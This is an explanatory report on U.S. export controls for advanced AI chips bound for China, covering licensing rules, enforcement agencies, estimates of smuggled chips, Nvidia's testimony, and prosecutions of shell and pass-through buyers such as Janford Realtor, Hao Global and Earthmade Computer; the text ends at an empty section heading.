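# Failed Audits and Uneven Enforcement in U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips

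## The rules on AI chips, the companies that sell them and the agencies that enforce them

The United States restricts the export of its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors that companies install in data centres to train and run AI models. The restrictions began on October 7, 2022, and China is their main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the U.S. Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses, says the aim is to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. BIS tightened the controls on October 17, 2023 and has revised them several times since.

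Sending a controlled chip to China requires a licence, but large numbers have gone there without one, through companies set up or used to hide the real buyer. This has raised questions about why sellers' and the government's checks on buyers missed these companies, and whether uneven prosecution has made the controls less of a deterrent.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the legal basis for the controls. Under it, BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out which goods need a licence, and for which countries, buyers and uses. Each controlled good has a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers containing them, so a server with controlled chips needs a licence just as loose chips do. The EAR rank chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied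 by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

### What needs a licence in December 2026

For export-control purposes China includes Hong Kong. "Presumption of denial" in the table means that BIS will normally refuse.

| Sale of controlled AI chips | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X or weaker, from the United States to a user in China, Hong Kong or Macau | Licence needed; case-by-case decision if the exporter meets set conditions |
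| More powerful chips to the same places | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Any controlled chip sent to China from a third country | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Any controlled chip to a company outside China whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Any controlled chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed since November 19, 2026, with an exemption for U.S.-headquartered companies |
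| Chips for a foreign data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Licence needed since November 19, 2026; case-by-case decision |

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on January 15, dropped the presumption of denial for some chip exports to China and Macau. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and may ship to China and Macau no more than half of what it ships to U.S. customers. The recipient must screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. An American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test what a sample of the chips can do before they leave the country, but it does not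 check where they end up. The chips are also subject to a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Actual trade under this policy has been small compared with the approvals. In November 2026, a House committee released records of licences that BIS granted between December 2025 and May 2026 for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia later shipped some chips, selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on November 17 that it had stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).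 The company has also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. A Chinese company can therefore still get a licence approved for an H200, at least on paper, but cannot currently get the chip from Nvidia.

On May 31, 2026 BIS confirmed that sales of AI chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company need a licence wherever the subsidiary is. The licensing requirements had been unclear because of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the rule book, and lawyers were unsure which of the older requirements it restated still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described an 18-month gap in enforcement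 during which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, without licences. Trump administration officials dispute that there was a gap.

The last two rows of the table come from a rule that BIS published on November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (Because of an executive order, it uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".) BIS chose the five countries because it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there, meaning that controlled goods could be moved to a place, user or use that the rules do not allow. Until the rule was published, a seller could ship to an independent company in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence. Whether a seller needed a licence depended on who owned the buyer and what it would do with the chips, and the seller relied heavily on the buyer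 for those facts. Several of the cases that Morrison Foerster summarises involve this gap. Prosecutors allege that the defendants passed off chips bound for China as purchases for customers in Malaysia, Thailand or Taiwan.

The same rule covers computing power that Chinese companies rent. BIS concluded in January 2009 that the EAR did not cover cloud computing, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips that it could not import. Now a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 570 chips at the 21,000 TPP ceiling, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until February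 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Retailers' and social media companies' recommendation systems are exempt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of BIS's current claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable".

BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence, whatever country they are in. BIS has long applied it only to the names and addresses listed, so it did not cover a listed company's subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which would extend the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule less than two months later, during trade negotiations with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year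 Update* (2026). A BIS notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), extends the suspension to January 10, 2027. The suspension matters less for AI chips because the headquarters test covers companies with a Chinese parent whether or not BIS has listed that parent, though both this test and the Affiliates Rule depend on someone finding out who the parent is.

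### Why the rules apply abroad

Sending a server from California to Malaysia is an export. Sending it on from Malaysia to China is a reexport and needs a licence even if no American takes part. Handing it to a different user inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer, which can need a licence too. In January 2026 a European company paid BIS $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking items within China to a factory on the Entity List.

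Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. The EAR apply to them through the foreign direct product rules, which cover certain foreign-made goods made with American technology, software or equipment. BIS used these rules in June 2026 when it fined Bosch, the German engineering company, about $36 million over sensors and software that its subsidiaries had produced in Germany for Huawei, using equipment derived from American technology.

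U.S. export controls still apply to goods after they leave the country. U.S. agencies sum up this principle as "the law follows the goods", a phrase that Avellar and Grunewald (2026) quote in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Enforcement is harder abroad, however. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but a criminal case against someone abroad requires an arrest and usually an extradition. Tracing a server through a foreign reseller's books may be impractical without help from that country's government.

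### One server on its way to a buyer

A server bound for a data centre in Malaysia might contain eight Nvidia chips. Nvidia designs the chips, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan makes them, and Nvidia then supplies them to a server maker. The main server makers that Avellar and Grunewald name are Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. After that delivery, Nvidia no longer has the hardware.

The server maker builds the chips into a machine, gives the machine a serial number and ships it, sometimes straight to the customer and sometimes to a distributor. A few large firms dominate distribution, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. They rarely sell to the final customer and instead supply a great many resellers, mostly small and scattered around the world. In sales through resellers, neither the server maker nor the distributor sees the machine after shipping it, and the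 reseller who delivers it may be the only party in the chain that has ever dealt with the buyer.

The buyer in this example is a cloud company, which keeps the server and rents out its computing power. Its staff have ready physical access to the server. Customers use it remotely, and the company may know them only as accounts. Some large buyers skip most of these steps and buy directly from Nvidia or a server maker, so the seller at least knows who the buyer is.

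When the supply chain includes a reseller, Nvidia and the server maker know exactly what they sold, while the reseller knows, or could find out, who has it. Avellar and Grunewald write that under the present rules, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after resale unless they had "knowledge" (a term with a specific legal meaning) that the reseller meant to divert the goods.

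Government records only partly fill this gap. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details electronically. BIS, the Census Bureau and customs can all read the filing, but the public cannot, and neither can a chip designer that wants to know who its distributor's customers are. The system also covers only shipments leaving the United States. If a server is exported from the United States to Malaysia and someone flies it to China a month later, the second trip produces no new U.S. filing. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia never enters the system at all.

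### Who enforces the rules

BIS issues the licences and polices them. Agents in its Office of Export Enforcement investigate suspected violations. BIS can subpoena documents and check on buyers abroad. U.S. Customs and Border Protection inspects cargo at ports and can hold it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) joins cases that involve foreign governments or organised smuggling networks. A case may start with any of these agencies or with a whistleblower.

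Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Its National Security Division oversees export-control prosecutions, but the U.S. Attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors for each district, usually take them to court. Different offices can therefore handle similar conduct. Prosecutors in southern Texas filed the Operation Gatekeeper cases, which concerned at least $160 million worth of AI chips. Prosecutors in the federal district that includes Los Angeles charged the two people behind ALX Solutions, a California company that allegedly shipped chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia.

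BIS has an internal board whose job includes keeping the agency's positions consistent across civil cases, but the board does not advise on whether to prosecute. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and settled a civil case with BIS, owing $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures. Bosch paid a civil penalty but avoided prosecution because the Justice Department gave it credit for reporting itself and cooperating.

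### Civil and criminal liability

BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving intent. A company that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence has broken the rules even if it made an honest mistake, though its state of mind will affect how much BIS asks for. The maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's page *Penalties*. The dollar figure dates from January 2025 and still stands. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) reports that the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 inflation adjustment for all such penalties.

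The fixed sum matters little for AI hardware, because twice the transaction value exceeds it for any transaction above $187,237, and a single eight-chip server can cost more than that. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, paid the maximum of twice the transaction value, about $252 million, over unlicensed reexports from South Korea. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, has argued that even these maximums are too low, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

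BIS can also revoke licences and issue denial orders. A denial order bars a person or company from any transaction in goods subject to the EAR, and bars everyone else from dealing with them in those goods. BIS can issue a temporary order without a prior hearing for up to 180 days, and can renew it. For a business that depends on American hardware, such an order may well do more damage than a fine.

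A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant acted willfully, which in practice means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. ECRA allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and BIS may then deny the convicted person export privileges for up to ten years. On a large shipment, the civil fine under the same Act can be many times the criminal fine, so prosecution mainly adds the possibility of prison. Prosecution is also much harder when the seller dealt only with a shell company, a firm with almost no business of its own that is used to hide the real buyer. The seller can say it believed the paperwork, and the people who knew it was false may be in China.

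## What counts as diversion, and how many chips are diverted

Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a forbidden place, user or use. Most known AI chip cases involve a forbidden place. For example, someone buys servers for a data centre in Malaysia, then sends them on to China. Handing the servers to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence is also diversion. Smuggling is a narrower term for physically bringing chips into China without a licence. Researchers have mostly tried to estimate smuggling, so their totals leave out chips that went to a forbidden user somewhere else.

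### Lawful resale and remote access

A resale becomes diversion when the new owner or the destination requires a licence that nobody has obtained. A reseller breaks no rule by selling to a buyer who needs no licence. So if a server's owner does not appear in the seller's records, that is a reason to ask questions, but there may be an innocent explanation.

Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Brokers there can advertise fairly openly, which has let journalists and researchers count them.

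Chinese companies can also use chips that stay abroad, by renting computing power from a cloud company. The customer sends its data and programs over the internet and gets back the results, such as a trained AI model. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes this practice, called remote access, as generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Grunewald wrote this eight days before BIS published its November 2026 rule on remote access, which covers only data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

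A rented chip in Malaysia may be nearly as useful to a Chinese AI developer as a smuggled one in Shanghai, which helps explain why politicians mention the two together. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chair, Senator Tim Scott, listing smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls, though only some of this activity is illegal.

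A rental can still hide a violation if the rented chips are in China or the customer actually owns them. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, rented Nvidia chips to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Grunewald comments that it looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. If a Chinese company did own them, the sale would have needed a licence wherever the servers were.

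These distinctions affect what an audit can establish. Suppose an auditor visits a Malaysian data centre and finds every server in place, running jobs for Alibaba. That rules out smuggling of those servers, and having a Chinese customer is not in itself a violation. But the auditor cannot learn from a server count who ultimately owns the company, or whether it rents out enough computing power to Chinese customers to come under the new rule. If a thousand servers are missing, they may be in China, in a warehouse or with a lawful buyer, and the auditor has to trace them before concluding that they were diverted.

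### How researchers estimate smuggling

There is no direct count of smuggled chips. BIS reportedly cannot investigate freely inside China, and American chip companies often do not know where their chips end up, as Grunewald and Fist (2025) explain in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Researchers therefore estimate the total by extrapolating from the cases and sellers that journalists and prosecutors have found.

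| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI, list of cases | Chips allegedly diverted or missing by the end of 2025 | Almost 300,000 H100 equivalents | — |
| Epoch AI, model | Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Grunewald | Smuggled and remotely accessed chips, November 2026 | Almost half of China's AI computing power | — |

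An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2023. By Epoch's figures, a newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents and an older A100 as about a third of one, so a total in H100 equivalents can differ considerably from the number of chips.

The CNAS estimate multiplies the number of vendors selling banned chips inside China by the number of chips each vendor sells in a year, using a range for both numbers. For example, 80 vendors selling 1,750 chips each would come to 140,000 chips a year.

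The number of vendors has some support. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores the next month. Sales per vendor are much less certain, ranging from 204 to 12,000 chips a year in the model as Epoch AI describes it. Much of the evidence comes from brokers, who have a reason to exaggerate their stock, and two brokers may be offering the same chips. On the other hand, a Chinese company that arranges its own smuggling does not appear in this market, which would make the estimate too low.

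Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The quantities on offer implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though they call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Some A100s in China could come from stockpiles bought legally before October 2022, but H100s could not, because they came out after the controls began. The listings are therefore better evidence that smuggling happens than of how much there is. Grunewald and Fist also write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which is more confident than their own model supports, since its range includes 20,000.

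### Epoch's list of cases and its larger total

Epoch AI relies partly on a list of cases in which prosecutors or journalists allege that chips left legitimate channels. The listed cases total almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, a figure Epoch describes as "neither a ceiling nor a floor" on actual smuggling.

Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. The larger, about half, involves employees of the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege they diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that sent most of them on to China, though Epoch notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth there. The other, almost two-fifths, involves about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, Epoch's total falls to about 170,000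 H100 equivalents.

The list could also be far too short. According to Grunewald, two people told The Information, a technology news site, that a former Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. That is more chips than in all of Epoch's cases combined, although it is unclear how many are counted in both.

To estimate all smuggling from the list, Epoch AI first discounts the allegations, because some may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then adjusts for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that 25 percent of smuggling has been detected, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. This detection rate is the least certain number in the calculation, and it has a very large effect on the result. The true total is four times the known amount if the rate is 25 percent, ten times if it is 10 percent, and 1.25 times if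 it is 80 percent. Epoch chose the range partly by looking at detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it says the available evidence is not enough to determine the true rate.

This method gives about 530,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch's second method updates the CNAS vendor calculation and scales it up to include chips that do not pass through brokers, which gives about 700,000. Epoch blends the two into a central estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power at the end of 2025.

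Epoch's model estimate for 2024, 169,000 chips, is close to the CNAS figure, but this is limited confirmation because Epoch took its main assumptions about vendors from CNAS. The newsletter ChinaTalk also built on the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If brokers misled reporters in 2024, all of these estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

Grunewald's figure of almost half is useful for judging how much Chinese AI developers depend on smuggled and rented chips, but it is a poor measure of lawbreaking because it counts legally rented chips the same way as smuggled ones. It is also a share of China's total, so it depends on how many chips China makes or legally imports. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 Nvidia H200s have entered mainland China since the U.S. government allowed those sales in December 2025.

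### What the totals imply about checks on buyers

Even the lower estimates imply that checks failed on large orders. In one reported case, a broker who called himself William arranged the sale of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, to a Chinese electrical appliance company. About eight orders of that size would add up to 20,000 chips, the low end of the CNAS range. The brokers in these reports dealt in hundreds or thousands of chips at a time, though small-time smugglers exist too.

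The totals don't show which check failed, or whether anyone made one, so finding out what went wrong requires looking at individual cases. A smuggled chip counts the same whether an inspector was deceived, a reseller ignored a warning or nobody asked any questions. William's order, for example, was so big that it triggered a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, according to a news report that Epoch AI quotes.

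No one can calculate a failure rate from these figures either, because that would require knowing how many suspicious buyers sellers turned away, as well as how many got through. Hundreds of thousands of chips could have been smuggled whether sellers blocked most attempts or hardly any.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Epoch's model shows smuggling rising between 2024 and 2025, partly because the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia had designed this weaker chip for the Chinese market, and the licence requirement gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers. The number of known diversions can rise when prosecutors bring more cases, even if actual smuggling is falling.

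### Nvidia's changing position

Nvidia long denied that there was a problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Newspapers had been reporting on the Chinese market for smuggled chips since the summer of 2024. Also in May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026).

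Huang, who had recently returned as chief executive, testified to Congress twice in December 2026. On December 1 he told two House committees under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. According to the Republican majority's summary, he would not say whether he stood by his earlier remark. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, also said Huang had admitted that some chips had gone to China.

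Two days later, Scott asked Huang in the Senate whether smuggling was taking place. Huang replied, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Huang's wording about Megaspeed changed between the two appearances. In his prepared statement for the House, quoted by Gioino, he said Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". In his prepared statement for the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so, and added that recent media reports have raised more questions.

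Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having lied in 2025. According to Faisal (2026), in *Warren Tells Huang 'You Lied to the Public'*, he answered, "It was not a lie," and explained that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not convinced it that Megaspeed had diverted chips. His explanation covers only what Nvidia believed about one customer, so it does not justify the much broader claim that there was no evidence of any diversion.

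Huang now places the problem further down the supply chain, after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer makers. He testified that "along the path there are sources of leakages" (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*). When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said that the end users were hard to identify because "they're not my customers".

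A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. In a written statement for the Senate, Huang said he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer that it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. His statement could be true even if smugglers have taken 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China, the top of Epoch's range, as long as the companies that bought from Nvidia looked genuine.

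## Shell, front and pass-through companies as buyers

A company that buys chips for someone else can be a shell, a front or a pass-through, and the type affects how likely the seller is to notice.

| Buyer | What it is | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Shell company | A company with almost no business of its own, used to hide who is buying | It lacks the staff, premises and revenue to explain the order |
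| Front company | A company with some real or apparent business that buys for a hidden party | Its business does not fit the order |
| Pass-through buyer | A company that the paperwork names as the end user (the party that will hold and use the chips) but that forwards them to someone else | It does not keep the goods |

A seller can look for shell and front companies before shipping by reading the buyer's accounts, visiting its address and asking how it will use the chips. A pass-through buyer may pass all of these checks because it can be a working technology company with an office and customers. The evidence against it appears when it sends the chips on, usually after the seller has been paid.

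These signs also turn up in honest companies. A new cloud company has few employees and no revenue, and may order servers before its data centre is finished. A distributor forwards nearly everything it buys.

The labels have no legal effect of their own, and prosecutors use words such as "front" more loosely than the table does.

### Janford Realtor

Prosecutors allege that four people used Janford Realtor, LLC, a company in Tampa, Florida, to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two of the four defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled the company, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors say 400 A100s reached China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of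 ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Axelbank (2026) reports in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* that a Tampa man who used the fake real estate office has since pleaded guilty.

Fortune (2025), citing the indictment, reported that Ho, Li and a third defendant, Jing Chen, first found Chinese customers who wanted Nvidia chips and then placed orders through Janford and another American company.

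Gregory Kehoe, the U.S. attorney in Tampa, called Janford "a complete front" in FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. Under the definitions above it was closer to a shell, because prosecutors say it never took part in a real estate transaction, despite having real estate in its name.

The buyer's name, which identified it as a realty company, was still the clearest warning a seller could have had. Kehoe asked what a Tampa realty company was doing sending graphics processors to Malaysia and Thailand. A seller inside the United States might not have known about those shipments, but it could have asked why a realtor wanted A100s. Property companies do build data centres, so the name alone would not have shown that the purchase was improper, but it would have justified asking which data centre the chips were for.

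The seller may not have wanted to check the buyer. Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied chips to Ho as a member of the conspiracy. If that is true, a check on Janford by Raymond would have been useless, because he already knew what he would find. His own suppliers would have seen a much more ordinary customer, an electronics company buying electronics. Ho also bought from vendors whom the indictment does not name, and some of them may have been deceived.

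### Hao Global

The Texas company Hao Global LLC and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). That is about forty times the $3.89 million that the Janford defendants allegedly received from China.

Hao Global belonged to the network that prosecutors pursued in Operation Gatekeeper. The network used warehouses inside the United States and straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for somebody else, and both limit what a seller can see. When one American company sells to another and delivers to an American address, the sale is not an export, so it normally needs no export licence and produces no export filing. The export papers are prepared later, without the original seller's involvement. In this case, according to the charging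 documents, they misstated the contents and destinations of the shipments.

A seller could still have asked Hao Global about its finances and premises. A company with no data centre and no record of reselling servers would have had trouble explaining purchases on this scale. But the smuggling charge did not depend on whether Hao Global had employees or other customers, so the guilty plea does not establish that it was a shell. Hsu's and the company's admissions are equally consistent with it being a pass-through buyer.

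Two other defendants in the operation, both charged with conspiracy, ran companies that would have looked less odd as customers. Benlin Yuan was chief executive of an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong owned a technology company in New York. An order for graphics processors suits the business of companies like these, so a seller looking for a mismatch like Janford's will not find one. Arnold & Porter advises sellers to identify the end user of AI chips even when the customer is American.

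### Earthmade Computer

Earthmade Computer Inc. is a technology company in City of Industry, California. In October 2026 federal agents arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). In it, an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government.

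Earthmade had the most convincing public presence of the three companies. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, found that its website offered a wide range of servers based on Super Micro hardware, one Dell server and several Nvidia products. A call to the company reached a recorded message in which a man said "Greg". That suggests a very small business for $300 million in sales. But Kovar wrote the day after the arrest, and a manufacturer that called in 2023 or 2024 might have found a busier office.

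A reseller is expected to pass servers on, so the important question was who would receive them. Prosecutors allege that Lui and others gave manufacturers false documents naming end users and destinations that needed no licence. The local news report *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) describes one order from the indictment, in which Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million in January 2024 and arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. At that price, about $281,000 each, the alleged $300 million scheme would amount to more than a thousand servers.

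The manufacturer in this example could have seen a computer reseller ordering servers for Malaysia, where the chips did not then require a licence. According to the packing list, the servers contained chips that required a licence for export to China, but so did every such server sold to Malaysia, lawfully or not.

A Malaysian government official may have had better evidence. In March 2024, two months after the order and two and a half years before Lui's arrest, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed the official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

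Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based companies between January and October 2024, more than half the value of the alleged scheme. Kovar describes them as shipping companies. If so, they were paying for servers they had no obvious use for. Earthmade's bank could see these payments, but a manufacturer would normally see only what Earthmade paid for its own orders.

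Earthmade is the closest of the three to a pass-through buyer but does not quite fit the definition. If the documents named a Malaysian company as the end user, that company was the pass-through and Earthmade was the reseller that vouched for it. A Southeast Asian company allegedly played a similar role in the case described in Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026).

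A sale like the one to Kuala Lumpur now needs a licence, so BIS would learn the buyer's name before the servers shipped. Morrison Foerster notes that the exemption for American-owned buyers in the five newly covered countries comes with a reporting duty for the exporter. The exemption is based on the assumption that an American owner makes diversion less likely, but Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade were all American companies.

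Sellers turn some of these buyers away. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* covers three people who allegedly planned to send servers to China through a Thai company. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had tried and failed several times to clear its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us". That statement covers only Nvidia's own sales, and prosecutors say the plan was to get servers from a California hardware company. Nvidia's refusal shows that its checks caught something, but a buyer it rejects can still try a server maker or a reseller.

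### Why lists of banned names miss new companies

The simplest check on a buyer is to compare its name with the Entity List. Sellers usually do this with software and stop the sale if they find a match. The check catches a listed company that orders under its own name, but it misses a company founded last month because the list has no entry for it.

Nettrix, a Chinese server maker, is the best-known example. BIS put Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, on the Entity List in June 2019. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that former Sugon executives had founded Nettrix about half a year after the listing, and that it had become one of China's largest makers of AI servers. BIS did not list Nettrix until March 2025, so for more than five years a seller checking the Entity List for its name would not have found it.

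Nettrix had products and customers, so it was not a shell or a front, and founding a company after leaving a listed one breaks no American rule. The example illustrates the limits of a list rather than fraud. It matters less for advanced chips after October 2022, when they began to need a licence for any buyer in China, listed or not. Before then, the need for a licence depended on whether the buyer was listed, and it still does for goods that need no licence for China in general.

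The restriction on a listed organisation still applies when it orders under an alias. Cadence, the chip-design software company, had a customer called Central South CAD Center. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS said this was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List, and that Cadence had "reason to know" it. A name search would have missed Central South CAD Center just as it missed Nettrix. But the sales to Central South were violations, unlike sales to Nettrix before 2025, which were lawful unless another rule forbade them.

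BIS can list new companies as it discovers them, but it has been slow to do so lately. Miller & Chevalier counted 143 entities added in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. Someone can register a company in days, but to list it, BIS has to identify it, gather evidence, agree on the listing with other agencies and publish a notice.

The list would not have helped with the three American companies, however quickly BIS worked. It covers foreign parties, so a Florida realtor or a California computer reseller cannot be on it.

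### Tracing who owns a buyer

If a seller learns nothing from the buyer's name, it can look for the buyer's owners, which is simple in principle. The seller finds the company in the official register of the place where it was formed and looks up its shareholders. If a shareholder is another company, the seller repeats the search for that company, until it reaches individuals, a government or a company with widely traded shares. It then checks every name it found against the lists and finds out where the company at the top has its headquarters.

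For AI chips the last step is often the decisive one, because of the headquarters test. The trail can break before it gets there, for several reasons:

- Many registers do not record owners. Most American states do not require a private company to name them when it registers. A federal law would have made companies report their owners to the Treasury Department, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.
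- Some registers hold the information but keep it from sellers. Singapore and Hong Kong require companies to record who controls them, and reserve those records for the authorities.
- The registered shareholder may be a nominee, who holds the shares for someone else. Registers generally record what a company files and do little to test it.
- Control does not always come from shares. A lender or a dominant customer can have great influence over a company without owning any of it, which is why Alibaba's reported loan to Megaspeed attracted attention.

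Different Chinese companies can have the same name in the Latin alphabet, and one company can have several English names, so a seller that searches only in English may miss a match or find a false one. Registration numbers avoid the problem, but the seller has to obtain them first.

Even a perfect ownership search would not have led to a parent company in China in any of the three court cases. Janford belonged to Ho, an American citizen living in Tampa, and Li, a Chinese citizen living in California. Hsu, an American citizen, owned Hao Global. Earthmade belonged to Lui, who lived a few miles from its office. The hidden party was the customer, which a shareholder register does not list.

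In two of the cases, the source of the funds revealed more than the ownership of the companies did. Prosecutors say the Janford defendants received their $3.89 million by wire transfer from China, and Earthmade's $176 million came from Malaysia. A seller may therefore learn more by asking where a buyer's funds come from than by asking who owns the buyer, though it must rely on whatever bank records the buyer chooses to show it.

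Ownership searches are more useful when the buyer is a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company, because the parent is often the real user and may not have hidden its connection to the subsidiary.

### The Affiliates Rule

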